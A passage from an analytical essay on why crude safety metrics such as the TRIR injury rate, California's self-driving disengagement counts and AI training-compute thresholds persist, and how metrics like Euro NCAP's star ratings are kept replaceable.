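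The law also makes the old metric easy to calculate. Most large US employers have to log recordable injuries whether or not they find the rate useful, so TRIR takes only one more line of arithmetic. Any other metric requires extra work, and a company that drops TRIR still has to keep the log.

The injury rate is also hard to replace because safety teams know how to classify injuries and their reporting systems already calculate the rate. Companies in the 2025 survey that planned to adopt a new way of assessing hazards expected to spend two or three years preparing. They had to buy or build software, train observers and check that different observers gave the same answers.

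Finally, the first company to change may look worse than the rest. Oguz Erkal and colleagues found that after companies began to consider alternatives to TRIR, their TRIR rose by 0.35 on average, or about 30%. One possible reason is that workers report more injuries when less depends on the count, although the analysis can't establish the cause. A company with an average starting rate would go from about 1.17 to 1.52. If its clients refused contractors above a hypothetical cutoff of 1.5, it could lose work even if the only change was that workers reported injuries more fully.

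### Why a better metric can lose

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a worse technology can win if each user makes it more valuable to the next. Metrics have this property, because a rate is more useful to a company when its competitors and clients use it too. One of Arthur's numerical examples can be applied to two metrics, A and B. The table gives the value of each to a new user:

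| Earlier users of the same metric | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first user picks A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A slightly more valuable and leaves B at 4, so the second user also picks A, and so does everyone else. Every user chose sensibly, but after 100 users A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it. The next user would prefer B only if at least 54 others already used it, so a switch may require a regulator or several large clients to act together.

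*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, questioned the most famous example of lock-in, the survival of the QWERTY keyboard. It found little good evidence that the rival layout was faster, and argued that if a switch is worth much more than it costs, somebody can profit from organizing it. The profit argument is weaker for safety metrics, because whoever persuaded an industry to adopt a better one could charge for only a small part of the benefit. But the point about evidence still applies, and anyone who blames lock-in for TRIR's survival also has to show that some other metric would prevent more injuries.

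### When everyone scores well

Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued in *The Performance Paradox* (1994) that measures tend to "run down", meaning they stop separating good performers from bad ones. This happens when people improve, when they learn to improve the number without improving the work, when an organization replaces its poor performers, or when it suppresses the remaining differences.

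As injury rates fall, it becomes harder to tell which contractor is safer, even if every improvement is real. To distinguish a contractor with a true TRIR of 8 from one with a true TRIR of 4, a client needs about 1.1 million hours of work from each, assuming the usual 80% power. If both contractors cut their rates by seven eighths, to 1 and 0.5, the client needs 9.1 million hours from each, although one is still twice as dangerous as the other.

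Companies have little reason to give up a saturated measure, because a low rate is still good publicity. In *Beyond TRIR*, Master (2026) announces that the builder Suffolk reached a TRIR of 1.01, the lowest in its history, then explains that serious injuries across the industry have stayed flat or risen while TRIR has fallen. AI developers abandon saturated benchmarks more readily, probably because a score that every competitor also gets doesn't help sell a new model.

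Meyer and Gupta also expected organizations to replace a run-down measure with one only weakly related to it, because a closely related measure would have run down too. If they are right, the most informative replacement is also the least comparable with the old records.

### TRIR's possible successors

While safety researchers were looking for alternatives, TRIR also became a standard figure for investors. In *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks*, Hallowell, Oguz Erkal and colleagues (2024) examined 40 corporate sustainability reports from 2021. TRIR appeared in 80% of them, but only three companies gave figures for activities meant to prevent injuries. All three of the reporting standards they compared include a recordable injury rate. The researchers chose the reports partly for convenience, so the percentages may not hold for other companies.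 But the standards apply widely, and the researchers warn that they could make TRIR harder to replace.

Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose high-energy control assessment as an alternative, which measures the share of deadly hazards that have a reliable safeguard. Bayona and colleagues compared this measure with TRIR. An observer lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy at a task, roughly the energy of an adult falling two meters. In the proposal's example, a crew lifting a small shelter onto a pipeline faces nine such hazards. Five have adequate safeguards, so the score is 56%.

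This is still a simple metric, since anyone with the observer's list can recompute it. It also produces data faster than waiting for injuries. A hundred visits with nine hazards each would give a margin of error of about three percentage points if the hazards were independent, and a wider one in practice because each crew has its own habits. But observers can raise the score by missing hazards that lack safeguards. If the observer at the pipeline overlooked two of the four, the score would rise from 5/9, or 56%, to 5/7, or 71%. Some companies make these assessments but don't use the score, because they fear that a target would spoil the data.

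Other companies count serious injuries and deaths, and some also count "potential" ones, where somebody narrowly escaped. This focuses attention on the right harms, but actual cases are rare and identifying potential ones takes judgement. Occupational Health & Safety reports that teams now debate at length what counts as a potential serious injury, much as they do what counts as recordable.

The oil industry has a separate standard for leaks, fires and explosions. After the Texas City disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for national process-safety indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which has four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious releases, such as those that kill someone or exceed a set quantity within an hour, and Tier 2 covers lesser ones. Tier 3 counts near misses, such as a pressure-relief device opening, and Tier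 4 tracks routine work, such as overdue inspections. Companies publish the first two tiers and mostly use the others internally. The usual rate is events per 200,000 hours worked, the same base as TRIR, although leaks depend more on equipment than on hours worked.

| Successor | Spread so far |
|---|---|
| High-energy control assessment | 26% of the 72 companies surveyed in 2025 do it, up from 20% a year earlier, and 19% use it as a metric |
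| Serious-injury measures | 65% of the 72 have a program to prevent serious injuries, but only one company bases bonuses on the serious-injury rate alone |
| Process-safety tiers | An established standard in refining and petrochemicals, which companies report alongside injury rates |

The survey figures probably exaggerate how far the first two have spread, because they come from the alliance that funded the case against TRIR. More companies also answered the survey in 2025, which may explain part of the rise. Even in this favorable group, 93% of the companies that track safety without tying it to pay still report TRIR. The process-safety standard spread further, perhaps because it filled a gap and companies could adopt it without giving up an injury rate.

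### California's count of disengagements

A regulator did replace a crude metric for self-driving cars. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver of a test car takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. California has required companies to report these events since 2014, and outsiders soon began ranking companies by miles per disengagement. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that the reports are not meant for such comparisons.

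In a hypothetical example, two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records 20 disengagements, two of them caused by system failures. The second tells its drivers to wait, and records five, four of them caused by failures. The second company drives four times as many miles per disengagement (20,000 against 5,000) but half as many per failure (25,000 against 50,000). A company can also raise its miles per disengagement by testing on easy roads.

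The count also missed a great deal of driving, including tests in other states and in simulation, cars with lower levels of automation, and commercial service under a deployment permit. Because of this last exclusion, a company's most mature operations disappeared from the record just as the public began to use them.

The California DMV adopted rules on April 28, 2026 that drop the count (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must now report miles driven, crashes, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, and the police can issue notices for traffic violations. The new definitions are much narrower. Hard braking, for instance, means slowing by at least three meters per second while braking harder than five meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of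 35 miles per hour or more.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. A takeover during testing now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This should fix the problem in the example, but the company has to judge which takeovers qualify, and outsiders can't check those judgments from a total. Commenters on the draft had asked for the narrower measure partly to reduce the reporting burden.

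California could make the change because one agency controlled the definition and probably few contracts or bonuses depended on it, but it still took 12 years. The department also dropped the old count when it introduced the new ones, so there will be no years of data on both to show how they relate.

### Thresholds for training compute

AI laws have also adopted a crude metric, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

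That model would be above the European Union's threshold and below California's. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties such as testing for serious risks. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models above 10²⁶ operations and adds requirements for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

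Thresholds based on training computation determine which developers have to examine their models more closely. They don't measure safety, but a rough number may be good enough for this purpose. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities can't find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. It proposes computation as the main trigger, with an expert panel that uses these tests to set the limit and revises it regularly.

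The main objection is that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several reasons. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or fine-tune an existing model for typically less than 1% of the original computation. A model can also do better if it uses more computation while answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the laws and rules it compared imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses while answering. SB 53 partly accounts for fine-tuning by adding the computation from a developer's later fine-tuning to the original total.

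Training methods improve as well. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's clear scope but notes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, below California's threshold.

Critics in Europe make the opposite complaint, that the threshold covers too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOPs within months. In the United States, former White House adviser David Sacks objected in November to a proposed cutoff at the same level, saying it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could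 Raise Costs*).

Both complaints can be right, and no single threshold resolves both. Raising the European threshold to 10²⁷ would exempt many ordinary models, but also a compact model that had learned most of its skills from a leading one. Lowering it would cover the compact model, but also hundreds of harmless ones. Counting the computation that models use while answering would address part of the problem, but much of that computation depends on customers, so developers could no longer know in advance whether the law applied to them.

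### Who may change the threshold

The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief governments on its plan for an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a threshold review among those priorities, but by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change.

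A simple metric is hard to replace partly because any new threshold determines which companies the law covers. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, while companies that have prepared for the current rules value predictability. Those with the power to revise a metric may therefore leave it unchanged.

California has less flexibility because the Legislature must pass any change to the definitions. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. The factors it must consider, listed on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, so a complicated capability score would start at a disadvantage. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have required a state agency to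 update the definition by regulation every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### Car ratings that change on schedule

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, routinely revises its metric. It publishes its plans years ahead. It tightened its tests every two or three years until 2026, when it moved to a regular three-year cycle. Buyers still see a star rating, but it now accounts for features that hardly existed when the program began in 1997, such as automatic emergency braking.

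The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005, and in 2017 it became the first car to get none. It was about as safe as it had been 12 years earlier, but its competitors had become safer and the standard had risen with them. If the test had stayed the same, nearly every new car would have earned five stars, and the ratings would have been little use for comparing them.

Carmakers can plan for each revision because they know the date and the new rules before they finish designing a model. Because revisions are scheduled, nobody has to prove the old test worthless before changing it, an argument that took years for both TRIR and disengagements. One organization also controls the star ratings, whereas a regulator defines a recordable injury and others control most uses of that definition.

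Because the tests are revised on a schedule, stars from different years aren't comparable, so a used-car buyer who sees five stars has to check the year of the test. The schedule's effect on road deaths is also hard to measure. The US government also awards cars up to five stars and has revised its tests at longer, irregular intervals, but American and European roads, cars and laws differ too much for a simple comparison to isolate the effect. The European stars do have some validity. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared them with Swedish accident records and found that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of 32 percentage points either way.

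### Ways to keep a metric replaceable

An expiry date ends a metric or a result unless somebody renews it. ANCAP, which rates cars in Australia and New Zealand, lets each rating lapse after six years. A law could do the same with a compute threshold, so that legislators would have to defend the old number to keep it. California's yearly recommendations put less pressure on legislators, because the threshold stays at 10²⁶ if they do nothing. There seems to be no direct evidence that expiry dates lead to better safety metrics, and a deadlocked legislature could let a useful threshold lapse with nothing to replace it.

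Organizations can also run the old and new metrics together for a few years. This preserves the old record while the new one builds up, and shows which organizations the two metrics rank differently. INGAA recommends that clients who keep injury rates in their scoring give twice as much weight to an index of preventive work, such as safety briefings and site visits by leaders. If TRIR and an insurance-based rate each count for 5% of a contractor's score, the index would count for 20%. The support for this ratio comes from Oguz Erkal's doctoral thesis, and Hallowell advised the group that wrote INGAA's guide, so the recommendation isn't independent of TRIR's critics. Most of the index counts activities, and a contractor can hold more briefings without making them useful.

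The evidence for reporting the old and new metrics together during a transition is indirect. In England's trial of new emergency-department standards, the 14 participating hospital organizations stopped reporting the four-hour figure and could no longer be compared with the others on it, a comparison that reporting both would have preserved. But the scorecard experiments suggest that evaluators who see a familiar shared measure next to an unfamiliar one may rely on the familiar one. A company that reports both would have to explain why the new one matters and set a date for dropping the old one, or it may end up reporting both indefinitely.

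Keeping a simple display while changing the calculation behind it avoids some of this trouble, because the public doesn't have to learn a new metric. Wisconsin's hospital ratings were displayed as pluses and minuses, and there is reasonable evidence that they led hospitals to act. No study has tested whether they would have kept working if the calculation had changed repeatedly. The letter grades for AI companies are hard to compare across editions because the indicators and panel changed. As with the transparency scores, grading one year under both methods would solve most of that problem with little extra work.

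### When to keep a flawed metric

A stable measure with a known flaw can be more useful than a better new one. A rate that always misses the same share of injuries still shows whether injuries are rising or falling, while a new index would take years to show this. People also know how others game the old metric, but they will discover the new one's weaknesses only after bonuses depend on it. A company with a bad record also has a reason to favor a new measure, since changing the metric erases the comparison with better years.

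Occupational Health & Safety takes this view of TRIR and argues for keeping it as a standard figure for regulators and boards, while using separate methods to learn about serious hazards. This removes much of the pressure on TRIR while preserving the record. One company in the 2025 survey stopped basing pay on TRIR and saw a large initial rise in recorded injuries, which it took as a sign of better reporting. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that removing the reward attached to an old metric may improve it.

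The argument for keeping a metric unchanged fails when its flaw is growing, as when workers report fewer and fewer of their injuries, or when the metric never covered the main danger. BP would not have learned any more about the risk of an explosion at Texas City from another decade of consistent injury records.
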